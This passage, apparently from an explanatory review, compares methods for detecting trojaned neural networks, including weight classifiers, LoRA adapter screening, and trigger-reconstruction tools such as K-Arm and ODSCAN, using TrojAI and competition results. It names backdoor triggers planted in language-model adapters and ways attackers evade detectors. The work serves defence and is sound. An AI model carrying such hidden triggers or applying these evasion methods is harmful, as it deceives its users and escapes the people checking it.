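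A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, and training from random starting weights is equally likely to produce any of them. The unit that responds to the yellow sticker might be number 17 in one model and number 300 in the next. A linear classifier that relies on position 17 would miss that unit in the second model.

The paper's solution is to sort the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest. In the tiny network, both versions then give (−1, 2) and (3, 5). Sorting keeps every value but loses the information about which units each weight connects. The table gives the AUROC with and without sorting.

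| Models | Architecture | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 challenge, handwritten digits | convolutional network | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge, animals and vehicles | ResNet | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, 100 kinds of object | ResNet | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge, German road signs | vision transformer | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
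| TrojAI, image classification | MobileNet | pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI, image classification | ResNet | pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI, image classification | vision transformer | pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made the method work on three of the four challenge tasks. It lowered scores on the TrojAI models, probably because models fine-tuned from one source keep their units in roughly the same roles, and sorting discards that alignment. The drop wasn't consistent, though. On the withheld test models from the same TrojAI round, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99. In the question-answering round, sorting lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.81.

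An attacker can also shuffle the units without affecting the model's behaviour. A TrojAI team at SRI International therefore built classifiers whose output does not depend on the order of the units. This restriction greatly reduces what the classifier has to learn. For example, a quadratic function of three inputs has 13 coefficients, but only four if it must ignore their order. According to Reese and colleagues, such a classifier scored 0.80 on malware detectors when it worked from the raw weights, compared with 0.67 when it worked from histograms of them. The obstacle is memory, as even ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights were too much for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes.

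### Patterns of neuron activity

Activation signatures come from running the model and recording how its neurons respond. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) look for groups of neurons that respond together, even if they aren't directly connected. They run a set of images through the network, compute the correlation ρ between each pair of neurons' activations, and define the pair's distance as 1 − ρ. They then raise a threshold from zero and link every pair whose distance is below it.

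As the threshold rises, separate clusters merge, and loops appear and later fill in. In a ring of four neurons with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and 0.3 across the ring, the loop appears at a threshold of 0.4, when neighbours link up, and fills in at 0.7, when links form across the middle. Its persistence is the difference, 0.3. The features Zheng and colleagues use include a network's greatest persistence and the average threshold at which its clusters merge.

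In trojaned networks they found persistent loops with strong links between neurons near the input and neurons near the output. They attribute these loops to a shortcut that forms because the last layers have to change the prediction as soon as the early layers respond to the trigger. They first examined this with both clean images and triggered ones, the latter of which a defender wouldn't have, and then adapted the method to work with a few clean images per model.

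### Adapters for language models

Recent work applies weight analysis to LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, small files that modify a language model. LoRA leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds a correction ΔW = BA to each chosen matrix, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries. People share adapters through public repositories, where an attacker can upload a trojaned one. Every adapter for a given model modifies the same starting weights, and the correction is available directly, so the defender doesn't need to subtract the original weights from the modified ones.

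Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, examine the corrections to four matrices in a late layer of the model. These belong to its attention mechanism, which controls how the model combines information from different words. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. The detector takes five numbers per matrix:

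- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme

The reasoning is that a rule such as "output this text when that word appears" is simple, so it should concentrate the correction in a few directions. A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained one for each of three model families, on 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters, and tested it on 50 of each kind. None of the three misclassified a test adapter.

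The result is strong, but the test was narrow. The training and test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", so the experiment doesn't measure transfer to new triggers. Each family had 50 clean test adapters, so seeing no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The most informative feature also differed between families (kurtosis alone averaged an AUROC of 0.98 for Llama but 0.79 for Gemma), so a detector for a new family needs labelled adapters from that family.

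Other studies also report near-perfect scores. *PEFTGuard* (2024) reports 98% to 100% accuracy on LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B, across several ways of inserting text trojans. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports perfect separation of backdoored and clean adapters for a small Qwen model, using the norms of the corrections to 196 matrices. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, however, found the norm to be the weakest of their five features, with an average AUROC of about 0.6. The two studies used different layers and training runs, so a feature that works perfectly on one collection of adapters may be nearly useless on another.

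### How closely must the reference models match?

A defender who has reference models doesn't need to specify the trigger's form. Linear weight classification ran the same way on image classifiers, object detectors, question-answering models and game-playing agents, whereas its competitors in TrojAI generally tailored their methods to each round. But the reference models contain particular triggers, so training on them still builds in some assumptions about the trigger's form. The detector's value therefore depends on how well it detects kinds of trojan that the reference models don't contain.

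Xu and colleagues tested this. Their random stickers covered at most 5 by 5 pixels, and they tried MNTD on larger triggers in the shape of an apple, a heart, a diagonal line, marked corners and a watermark. AUROC ranged from 0.97 to nearly 1.0 on digits and from 0.89 to 0.98 on the animal-and-vehicle dataset. MNTD also scored at least 0.98 on trojans that shift every label to the next one, although all its reference models had a single target label. Scores fell further, to between 0.81 and 0.90, on classifiers that tell dogs from cats when the reference set lacked the suspect's architecture. Those tests used only 32 suspects per architecture and a smaller reference set, which may account for some of the drop.

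In the linear weight classification paper, the detector was fitted on one trigger and tested on another, using 400 small clothing classifiers trained with either a checkerboard or a watermark trigger. The AUROC was 0.83 to 1.0 with sorted weights and 0.45 to 0.63 without sorting. The clothing models otherwise shared their task, architecture and training procedure. The same method scored 0.52, close to chance, in TrojAI's round 13, an object-detection round in which the test models differed from the training models in distribution as well as triggers. The method can evidently handle a new trigger when everything else stays the same, but not always a broader change.

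Some measurements transfer better. Reese and colleagues describe a detector for game-playing agents that measures how strongly each part of the agent's view affects its choice of action. It scored 0.99 in the round its developers built it for and 0.98 in a later round with new environments, without retuning. The trojaned agents showed no aversion to dangerous squares, which is a more general symptom than a particular set of weights.

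One kind of weight analysis can work without reference models. In many classifiers, the final layer multiplies non-negative features by one row of weights per label. If a trojan works on every image, the target label must score highest on features from all kinds of signs, so its row tends to accumulate large positive weights. A team at the University of California San Diego adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the full range. With row sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0, Q is 1.7 / 2.0, or 0.85, and the last label looks suspicious. But the natural variation in row sums depends on the architecture and dataset, so reference models still help to set the threshold.

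### Where weight analysis struggles

Reese and colleagues report that detection accuracy fell as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They attribute this to large networks' ability to spread a trojan over many slight changes, whereas a small network needs a few conspicuous ones. A large network has the most spare capacity when its task is easy. They caution that the decline may partly reflect too few reference models, because larger models yield more features and so require more reference models to avoid overfitting.

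Ordinary compression methods such as pruning, which deletes weights, and quantisation, which stores them less precisely, can also create patterns that resemble a trojan or hide a real one. A detector may flag a clean model with unusual weights if it is too sensitive, or miss trojans if it is too cautious. Reese and colleagues add that attackers can also evade detection by spreading a trojan across layers or adding harmless-looking noise to the weights. MNTD is open to a similar evasion if the attacker knows its queries and meta-classifier.

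Because weight analysis doesn't produce a trigger to test, Reese and colleagues suggest using it to screen many models quickly, then running trigger reconstruction on the ones it flags. This would save most of the search time but miss any trojaned model that weight analysis didn't flag.

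## Does reconstruction beat feature-based detectors?

Screening models by their weights and then confirming the suspects with a trigger search makes sense only if the search is more trustworthy than the screening. There are good reasons to think it is, but each has a counterargument, and the competition scores are more mixed than those reasons would lead one to expect.

### Reasons to expect it, and the replies

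Reconstruction tests directly for the faulty behaviour that defines a trojan. If a small patch makes a classifier label photographs of every kind of sign "speed limit", the classifier has the fault the defender is looking for, whatever its weights look like. A feature-based detector measures something that correlated with trojans in the reference models, often without anyone knowing why. For example, *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* reports that layer norms carry reliable information about poisoning, but has no strong justification for why they should. If the correlation came from how the reference models were trained, it may disappear when an attacker trains differently.

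But reconstruction also relies on an indirect sign. Neural Cleanse can find a working pattern for any label, so it judges a model by the patterns' relative sizes. Some feature-based detectors, such as MNTD, also test behaviour by querying the model. The two approaches therefore differ in degree, and reconstruction differs most from weight analysis.

A second advantage is that reconstruction needs no reference models, which the buyer of a single classifier may be unable to find or train. Mazeika and colleagues agree that search methods typically need no training set of networks, but add that they benefit from tuning. Without labelled models to tune on, a defender has to accept the developer's settings, including a threshold that may not suit the model. The leading TrojAI teams used labelled models, as TopoTrigger does to evaluate its candidates. The row-sum test on a classifier's final layer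 is feature-based but can also run without reference models.

Reconstruction also gives the defender a candidate trigger to test. Weight analysis gives a probability but no explicit evidence of a trojan, which Reese and colleagues note makes it hard to prove that anyone tampered with the model. A defender with a candidate patch can paste it onto new photographs and show the result to the supplier. This proves that the patch works, but not that somebody planted it. Reese and colleagues report that some patches succeed more than half of the time in object detectors that nobody attacked. Reconstructed triggers for real trojans in object detectors often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time, so a defender can't tell the two apart by success rate alone.

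The check also works only when the search finds a patch. Otherwise, the defender has nothing to paste and can't tell whether the model is clean or the search failed. Suppose a search finds a convincing patch in 80% of trojaned models and 5% of clean ones, and half of all models are trojaned. Finding a patch then raises the probability of a trojan from 50% to 94%, but finding none only lowers it to 17%.

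Finally, reconstruction reveals the target label and a trigger the defender can use to repair the model. The defender can paste the reconstructed patch onto correctly labelled photographs and train the model to ignore it. Reese and colleagues describe DBS, a method from the Purdue team that reconstructs trigger words in text classifiers. When the team used the reconstructed words for repair, the attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%.

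Repair doesn't always need a reconstructed trigger, however. A method from SRI International called PSMA compares a model's neuron activity on an incoming image with its activity on 300 reference images, then corrects the activity so that the model gives the right label. TrojAI scores repairs of trojaned classifiers by their fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of clean accuracy kept).

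PSMA's fidelity was at least 0.94 on road-sign classifiers, compared with 0.52 for pruning weights. But the SRI team trained PSMA on 288 labelled classifiers, with triggered images for the trojaned ones. PSMA doesn't need to search for a trigger because its training uses reference models, as well as triggers that a defender wouldn't normally have.

### The TrojAI leaderboard

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger in the later phases. They support this with 30 scores from three teams over 17 rounds. The best evidence in that list is that the Purdue team's AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in eleven rounds between June 2020 and February 2023, although the tasks ranged from image classification to question answering and object detection.

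Other teams' searches were less reliable. In the February 2021 image-classification round, Purdue scored 0.90 and SRI 0.93, but the Indiana team scored 0.61. In August 2020, the Indiana team had an AUROC of 0.71 and an average cross-entropy of 6.19, which a detector would also get by assigning a probability of 0.2% to the correct answer on every model. Some of the searches in the list therefore performed much worse than a good feature-based detector, and reconstruction methods vary widely in quality.

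The list contains no feature-based detectors for comparison, but *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* reports scores for five of the same rounds. The table gives AUROC first, then cross-entropy. The second column shows the average number of labelled training models per architecture.

| Round | Reference models per architecture | Best score listed under trigger inversion | Linear weight classification |
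| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 72 | 0.96 / 0.17 (Purdue) | 0.96 / 0.26 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 96 | 0.86 / 0.48 (SRI) | 0.99 / 0.10 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 40 | 0.93 / 0.28 (Purdue) | 0.52 / 1.14 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 119 | 1.00 / 0.11 (SRI) | 1.00 / 0.08 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 111 | 1.00 / 0.06 (SRI) | 0.89 / 0.69 |

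Reconstruction wins two rounds, loses one and ties two on AUROC if the SRI team's scores for game-playing agents count as reconstruction, but they probably shouldn't. The only detector that Reese and colleagues describe for those rounds measures how strongly each part of an agent's view affects its choice of action, then passes these measurements to a classifier trained on agents already known to be clean or backdoored. They state that it performs no explicit trigger inversion. It is therefore feature-based by the definitions used here.

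The same problem affects all four perfect scores in the list (AUROC 1.00), two from the rounds with game-playing agents and two from a language-model round. In the language-model round, Purdue reconstructed the attacker's target output instead of the trigger, and SRI measured how strongly the model had memorised certain sequences. The highest score clearly from trigger reconstruction is Purdue's 0.96. This also weakens the claim that reconstruction pulled ahead as models grew, since the largest models in the list are the language models.

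That leaves three rounds with a real comparison between the two approaches. Each approach clearly won one round, and they tied in the other. The listed score of 0.86 for September 2022 may also understate how well a trigger search could do. The Purdue team isn't listed for that round, but nine of its detectors met the evaluators' quality threshold in a later analysis and averaged 0.905, which is still well below 0.99. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap, because an AUROC of 0.86 measured on 200 models, half of them trojaned, has a standard error of about 0.03.

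Both sets of scores are also selective. The linear weight classification paper concentrated on active rounds with at least 40 training models per architecture, where its method had a reasonable chance of working. Reese and colleagues list the rounds in which the three teams applied their methods successfully, by their count more than half of the programme.

### Why February 2023 went so differently

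The object-detection round of February 2023 is the best evidence for reconstruction. Linear weight classification did barely better than chance, and its cross-entropy of 1.14 means it made confident wrong predictions. Only one technique in the round had an AUROC above 0.8, and it used a form of trigger inversion.

A shortage of training models is an obvious explanation. The teams had 121 labelled models to learn from across three architectures, or about 40 per architecture. (Reese and colleagues also give a figure of 185 for this round, but that counts the models the evaluators analysed afterwards, excluding the training models.) Linear weight classification generally needs about 50 per architecture, and it had 96 in September 2022.

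But the shortage can't be the whole explanation. A question-answering round had the same 40 training models per architecture, 120 across three architectures, and the method scored 0.97 there. The variety of architectures can't explain much on its own either, because the September 2022 round also had three and the method fits a separate classifier to each. More architectures hurt mainly by leaving fewer reference models for each classifier.

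The mismatch in distribution and triggers between the training and test models probably mattered more. Purdue's researchers similarly say in the TrojAI report that the August 2022 object-detection round favoured classifiers trained on labelled models because it used a single dataset and two architectures, while the later round mixed several datasets. They developed the winning method, so they have an interest in this explanation, but the evaluators' own analysis supports it.

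The evaluators measured how much each detector's accuracy changed with the properties of the models it examined. Purdue's ten qualifying detectors were insensitive to the choice of dataset. The evaluators had to relax their threshold to have any detectors to compare with Purdue's. This admitted two from SRI and three from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), whose main contribution to the programme was a method based on weight statistics. The SRI detectors had an average AUROC of 0.76 and the ICSI detectors 0.72, and they were about three times as sensitive as Purdue's across all the properties. The ICSI detectors performed poorly on two of the background image collections, and SRI's on one of those two.

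SRI also tried several kinds of evidence in this round. One detector stamped candidate triggers onto images, summarised how the model's output would respond to changes in each weight, and scored 0.51. Another used the same kind of images but counted how often the model mistook each class of object for each of the others, and scored 0.76. Counting mistakes is closer to testing behaviour than summarising the effects of weight changes, so the result fits the argument for reconstruction, but two detectors from one team are weak evidence for a general rule.

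### Ready-made detectors in the 2022 challenge

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge gave feature-based detectors nearly ideal conditions. Its organisers released 1,000 labelled networks for the detection track, 250 for each of four image datasets, with one architecture per dataset. Entrants had five times as many reference models per architecture as linear weight classification usually needs, and the test networks came from the same source. The organisers forbade entrants to train more trojaned networks, so that teams with more computing power would not gain an advantage.

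The table compares the best entry in each track with the ready-made baselines. Mazeika and colleagues didn't use ABS as a baseline for locating triggers, because its developers designed it mainly for detection.

| Track | Best entry | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MNTD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting trojans (AUROC) | 0.9998 | 0.737 | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Naming the target label (accuracy) | 98.6% | 55.7% | 41.6% | 28.6% |
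| Locating the trigger (overlap) | 28.4% | 6.6% | – | 5.5% |

Neural Cleanse led the baselines in every track. This result most favours reconstruction as a standard of comparison, since MNTD did worse despite the advantage of learning from labelled networks. The lead of 0.10 in detection is modest, however, and ABS, which also reconstructs triggers, did no better than MNTD. All three were weak because the organisers made the trojans hard to find. They fine-tuned each trojaned network from a clean one, penalised differences from clean networks, and trained it to behave normally when the input carried a slightly wrong trigger. Half of the triggers also covered the whole image, which doesn't suit a search for small patches.

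The winning team, Exness, used a much simpler approach than any of the baselines. It computed summary statistics of each layer's parameters, joined them into one list and fitted simple regression models to the labelled networks. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.9998, and the second- and third-place teams, QCRI and HRI, scored 0.9996 and 0.995. If half of the 1,000 test networks were trojaned, Exness's detector rated the clean network as more likely to be trojaned in about 50 of the 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, compared with about 66,000 for Neural Cleanse.

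A layer's mean or standard deviation doesn't depend on the order of its units, so detectors that use these statistics don't need the sorting step that linear weight classification required.

Mazeika and colleagues found the strength of these methods surprising, given how many parameters a network has. They suggest that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, which would help defenders. But the organisers made the trojaned networks by training clean ones further, with additional penalties. Unless the clean networks in the dataset went through comparable extra training, the weight statistics may partly have detected that training instead of the trojans. A reconstruction method couldn't succeed this way, because extra training alone doesn't create a small patch that works on every image.

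Feature-based detectors can also perform very differently from one another. MNTD and Exness both learned from networks known to be clean or trojaned, but MNTD, which examines outputs, ordered 63% of pairs correctly, while Exness, which examined parameters, ordered nearly all of them correctly. The organisers' penalties apparently disguised the networks' outputs better than their weights.

### Naming the label and locating the trigger

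The challenge's other two detection tasks suit reconstruction better. Entrants received 2,000 networks for each, with 500 labelled for training. Because every network has a trojan, a search method needs no threshold and only has to pick the label with the most suspicious pattern to name the target label.

Random guessing would name the right label about 6% of the time, since the four datasets have 10, 10, 43 and 100 labels. MNTD's 28.6% shows that a feature-based detector can learn something about the target, but Neural Cleanse was right almost twice as often, though it wasn't designed for these trojans. It still chose the wrong label for 44% of the trojaned networks. This helps explain its weak detection score, because a search that can't identify the target label in a trojaned network is unlikely to distinguish that network from clean ones.

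Better search methods identified target labels much more accurately. The PurdueRutgers team combined PixelBackdoor with K-Arm, the scanner that concentrates on promising labels, and named 96.2% of targets correctly. Two other teams that used trigger inversion as part of their approach, HRI and Exness, reached 98.6% and 95.5%. With the right optimisation, reconstruction can therefore find the target label of trojans that defeat Neural Cleanse.

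Locating the trigger was much harder. The organisers scored each answer by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover. If the true trigger is a square of 4 by 4 pixels and the prediction is the same size but two pixels too far right, the squares share 8 pixels and cover 24, so the score is 33%. If the prediction is also one pixel too low, they share 6 pixels and cover 26, and the score falls to 23%.

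HRI won with an average of 28.4%, just ahead of PurdueRutgers with 28.1%. Exness came third with 11.1%, although it had done nearly as well as PurdueRutgers at naming labels. Mazeika and colleagues report that HRI's predictions usually overlapped the true trigger. A typical answer was thus in roughly the right place but far from an accurate outline.

For ordinary trojans, a poor overlap may not be a failure, because several patterns can activate the same trojan. That explanation is weaker here because the organisers trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers, which Mazeika and colleagues say makes recovering the original a well-defined task. The low scores therefore count against the claim that reconstruction reliably recovers the attacker's trigger. A defender could use the correct target label to direct further tests, but should be careful about basing a repair on the recovered patch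 alone.

### Detectors that learn the test

A detector can score well in a competition because it has adapted to that competition. TrojAI's evaluators tested for two forms of this, using the image-classification rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. They ran the detectors from each round on models from the other two to check whether the detectors were too specialised. For the February round, they also compared results on the training models with results on two sets of withheld models to check whether the detectors had memorised their training data.

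Reese and colleagues report both problems, including among teams that used reconstruction. Purdue's August 2020 detectors did well on their own round, transferred slightly to the December models and did poorly on the February ones. SRI's February 2021 detectors did well on their own round but not on the earlier two. A team from ARM and the University of California San Diego had the same trouble with its December detectors.

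Purdue's submissions improved with each round, and by February 2021 some handled the August models well and the December models reasonably. But the heat maps behind these findings show cross-entropy, so we can't tell from them whether a detector ranks unfamiliar models wrongly or ranks them correctly but gives badly calibrated probabilities. Some of the apparent failure to transfer may be due only to a badly placed threshold.

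Purdue's entries in the February round show how a search method can overfit. The first performed poorly. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on the withheld ones. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the withheld ones, and it was the first to meet the programme's target. The search doesn't learn from reference models and in principle doesn't need them, but its developers use them to choose settings and decision rules, so the method can still become dependent on them in a competition.

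The evaluators also checked whether teams had learned about the test set from their own scores, since they could submit many times. If they had, their detectors should have done better on the test set than on a holdout set that the evaluators used more sparingly. The evaluators found no significant difference.

### Size and spare capacity

Some evidence beyond the leaderboard supports the claim that reconstruction does better on larger models. Linear weight classification did poorly in the TrojAI language round of January 2022. To test whether a shortage of reference models was the reason, the paper's researchers added models from the test set, which was three times larger than the training set, and evaluated on the holdout set. The average AUROC was 0.77, while the reconstruction methods of Purdue and SRI scored 0.92 and 0.85 on that round's leaderboard. The test sets differ, so the figures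 aren't strictly comparable, but a lack of reference models evidently wasn't the only problem.

On question answering, the hardest task in that round, linear weight classification worked better on DistilBERT and Electra than on RoBERTa, which the paper describes as more complex. This fits the idea that spare capacity makes trojans harder to detect. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* therefore proposes building models no larger than their task requires, so that any trojan has to disturb weights already in use. The paper doesn't test this defence, which would be difficult to apply to general-purpose models.

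In the evaluators' simulations with very small networks, information about each class was spread across several layers, and the last layers carried less information about trojans than the earlier ones. A detector that examines only the final layer may therefore miss evidence in other layers. Reconstruction doesn't require choosing a layer, because it uses the whole network to search for an input that changes the output.

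### Combining the two

Results from SRI suggest that reconstruction and feature-based detection can complement each other. A variant of the team's histogram method replaced weights with gradients computed on inputs that carried candidate triggers. These gradients indicate which weights affect the model's response to the trigger, so the detector can focus on those weights.

Adding the gradients to the weights raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.90 for the image classifiers of September 2022, and from 0.67 to 0.91 for a set of malware detectors. It did not help with the object detectors of February 2023. Reese and colleagues suggest that the candidate triggers supplied by the search may have failed to activate the trojans, or that the triggers were too diverse to leave a consistent signature.

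Most of the challenge winners used different approaches for different datasets and architectures, and Mazeika and colleagues leave open whether a single method could do as well. Choosing the best detector for each architecture is sensible when labelled models show which one works, but it helps less when a defender faces an unfamiliar architecture and has no way to make that choice.

### What a fair comparison would require

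The most important condition is the number of reference models. Feature-based detectors easily beat the ready-made searches when they had 125 clean and 125 trojaned networks per architecture, from the same source as the test networks. When they had only about 40 models per architecture and the test models came from a different distribution, linear weight classification failed and Purdue's search worked. A public repository that scans thousands of similar models might be in the first situation, while a company that has bought a single model is closer to the second.

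A fair comparison also requires equal effort on each detector. Linear weight classification ran unchanged against detectors tailored to each round, which makes its win in September 2022 more impressive than its score alone. In the challenge, by contrast, entrants could refine their methods over many submissions while Neural Cleanse ran as a baseline, so the gap between 0.9998 and 0.737 partly reflects the difference between a specially prepared detector and one designed three years earlier for other trojans. PurdueRutgers' success at naming target labels shows how much preparation can improve a search.

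The test models should vary in ways unrelated to trojans. In the object-detection round of August 2022, the evaluators analysed 70 detectors from ten teams. Average accuracy was 94% on models with fewer than four epochs of training (passes through the training data) and 75% on the rest. It was 95% on models trained without random changes to image colour and brightness, and 79% on models trained with them. If the clean and trojaned models in a test differ in such details, a feature-based detector can score well by recognising the training procedure.

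Controlling all of these details would take far more models than anyone has built. For the image-classification round of February 2021, the evaluators estimated about 900 million possible combinations of the properties they could control, and they had around 300 models to analyse. Their conclusions also changed from round to round. Trojaned models with low accuracy were harder to detect in that round, but models with high accuracy were harder to detect in September 2022.

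A more decisive experiment would hold back an entire source of models, with its own datasets, triggers and training procedure, and give each detector 0, 10, 50 and then 250 reference models from other sources. It would fix every threshold before the test and report the false-alarm rate as well as AUROC. Linear weight classification's result on the game-playing agents of August 2023 shows why the threshold matters. Its AUROC was 0.89, but its cross-entropy of 0.69 was no better than answering 0.5 for every model.

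## How much does a scan cost?

Entrants in TrojAI had about 10 minutes to scan each model in most of the early rounds. Neural Cleanse would have run out of time in all of the first four rounds, according to *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021). Trigger searches are slow mainly because the defender doesn't know which labels the trojan involves and has to repeat the search for each possibility.

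### One search per label, or one per pair

If the sticker makes the classifier label every kind of road sign "speed limit", one search per label is enough to find the trojan. But an attacker can train the classifier so that the sticker affects only stop signs. A search for a patch that works on every kind of sign will probably miss this trojan. The defender then has to guess both the source class and the target label, and search with images of that source class alone. With N labels, there are N(N − 1) pairs of source and target. The table assumes that each search takes one minute.

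| Labels | Searches by label | Time | Searches by pair | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 10 minutes | 90 | 1.5 hours |
| 43 | 43 | 43 minutes | 1,806 | 30 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 17 hours | 999,000 | 694 days |

A trojan that affects several source classes doesn't require any more searches, because its trigger works on each of those classes separately.

One minute is optimistic for a large model. On ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 labels, Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours to search by label, or 220 seconds per label. At that speed, searching by pair would take seven years. They tried searching by pair on a set of trojans with a single source class but couldn't complete the search.

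One way to save time is to start every search and drop the unpromising ones early. Wang and colleagues suggested running ten steps per label and continuing only with the labels whose triggers are smallest by then. When Shen and colleagues tested this on TrojAI models, it classified only 58% of them correctly. In one model with 14 labels, the true target was not among the best five after ten steps. ABS saves time by investigating only ten neurons, so it can also miss the right one. In one trojaned model, the responsible neuron ranked 134th.

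### K-Arm: follow the shrinking trigger

K-Arm spreads short bursts of optimisation across labels instead of committing to a shortlist. It is named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. In K-Arm, each "arm" is a label or a pair of labels, and each play is one burst. A burst ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still converts 99% of the images, or after ten passes through the images.

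K-Arm first gives every arm two bursts. After that, it usually picks the arm with the highest score:

score = (first trigger size − current size) / time spent + β / current size.

The first term measures how fast the trigger has been shrinking, and the second is larger for triggers that are already small. (The paper prints the subtraction in reverse, but its explanation makes clear that faster shrinking should raise the score.) Shen and colleagues set β to 100,000.

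Suppose label A's trigger has shrunk from 5,000 to 3,000 in 20 seconds, and label B's from 2,000 to 1,800 in the same time. A scores 100 + 33 = 133 and B scores 10 + 56 = 66, so A gets the next burst even though its trigger is larger. If A's trigger reaches 400 after 200 seconds, its score is 23 + 250 = 273, nearly all from the second term. The trigger for a trojaned model's target label can shrink slowly at first, but it tends to keep shrinking after the others have stalled.

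In 30% of turns, K-Arm picks an arm at random, regardless of the scores. Shen and colleagues keep this randomness because early results are unreliable. The true target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of the trojaned models they sampled after the first two bursts, compared with about 90% by the end of the search. Giving every label a longer trial at the start would take far more computation, and the number of bursts needed varied between rounds.

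Random picks help only if there are few arms. A given label's chance of getting a random burst each turn is 1.5% with 20 arms but only 0.03% with 1,000. The two initial bursts per arm also require too much computation when there are a million arms, as there are for an ImageNet classifier if the defender searches by label and by pair.

K-Arm therefore screens the labels before it starts. Poisoned training teaches a classifier to associate both the sticker and the ordinary features of a stop sign with "speed limit", so the target label tends to score fairly high even on clean images. When searching by label, K-Arm keeps only labels that score in the top quarter on at least 65% of the clean images. The screening runs the model once on each image, and it reduced the 1,000 ImageNet labels to 20.

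| Method | TrojAI rounds 2–4: time | Accuracy | ImageNet, search by label: time | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | about 32,000 s | 57% | 221,000 s | 71% |
| K-Arm without screening | 1,773 s | 79% | 19,000 s | 88% |
| K-Arm with screening | 138 s | 78% | 224 s | 100% |
| K-Arm with screening and a reverse search | 278 s | 89% | – | – |

The reverse search checks whether an equally small patch also turns the target class into the source class. If one does, that suggests the two classes naturally resemble each other. The ImageNet accuracies come from only 14 models.

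Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cuts scan time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. The range is wide because the reduction depends on the number of labels. On the first round's models, which had five labels, K-Arm took 276 seconds and Neural Cleanse 624, a reduction of only 56%. On ImageNet, the search was 12 times faster with the bandit method alone and 85 times faster with screening. Most of the speedup on large models therefore comes from screening, a simple test on clean images that works only if the trojan has left a trace in the model's ordinary scores.

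### ODSCAN: too many boxes

Object detectors are harder to scan than classifiers. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image and labels it. A trojan can change the label, but it can also make the detector miss an object, misplace its box or report an object that isn't there. *ODSCAN*, by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, counts about two billion possible boxes in a 300-by-300-pixel image. A naive search would have to consider every target class, every trigger position and every box the trojan might affect.

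ODSCAN first chooses a few likely pairs of source and target classes. It pastes random patches on or near objects of each class and records how highly the detector then scores every other class. It keeps the five highest-scoring pairs, out of 992 for a detector with 32 classes. The reasoning is that a poisoned detector needs only a small trigger to change the source class to the target class, so even a random patch may move the scores noticeably. "Background" counts as a class, so a disappearing object is treated as one that changes to background.

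This shortcut can fail too. ODSCAN missed two of 16 trojans that make an object appear where the trigger is. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these triggers were too complex for the random patches to approximate, so the correct pair may have been left off the shortlist.

For each chosen pair, ODSCAN must identify which boxes the trojan affects. SSD, a common type of object detector, computes 8,732 candidate boxes per image and discards all but a handful. The candidates are dense enough that one usually lies close to any box the attacker might have chosen. ODSCAN also assumes that a trigger works best near the object it affects, which limits where the patch has to go.

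To find a trigger that relabels an object, ODSCAN first pushes all the candidate boxes around that object towards the target class at once. This rarely produces a working trigger, because most of the boxes will never change and their gradients outweigh the rest. But a few boxes become slightly more confident in the target class. In the second stage, ODSCAN multiplies each box's loss by that confidence, so the boxes that have started to change dominate the search. In one example, the loss fell slightly over 20 passes in the first stage, then dropped steeply in the second.

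ODSCAN also restricts the patch to a polygon. It starts from a square, usually 5% to 10% as wide as the image, and cuts each corner with a straight line. If a line crosses the two edges at distances a and b from the corner, a pixel at distances x and y along the same edges survives when

bx + ay − ab > 0.

A hard cutoff would have no useful gradient, so ODSCAN replaces it with a steep S-shaped curve. The search adjusts the eight numbers that define the four lines, along with an ordinary mask and pattern inside the square.

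The polygon improves accuracy more than speed. One TrojAI object detector responded only to a precise grey triangle. Cheng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the right location, size and target class, but the pattern it produced seldom worked, while ODSCAN's triangle worked on every image.

### Fifty hours against ten minutes

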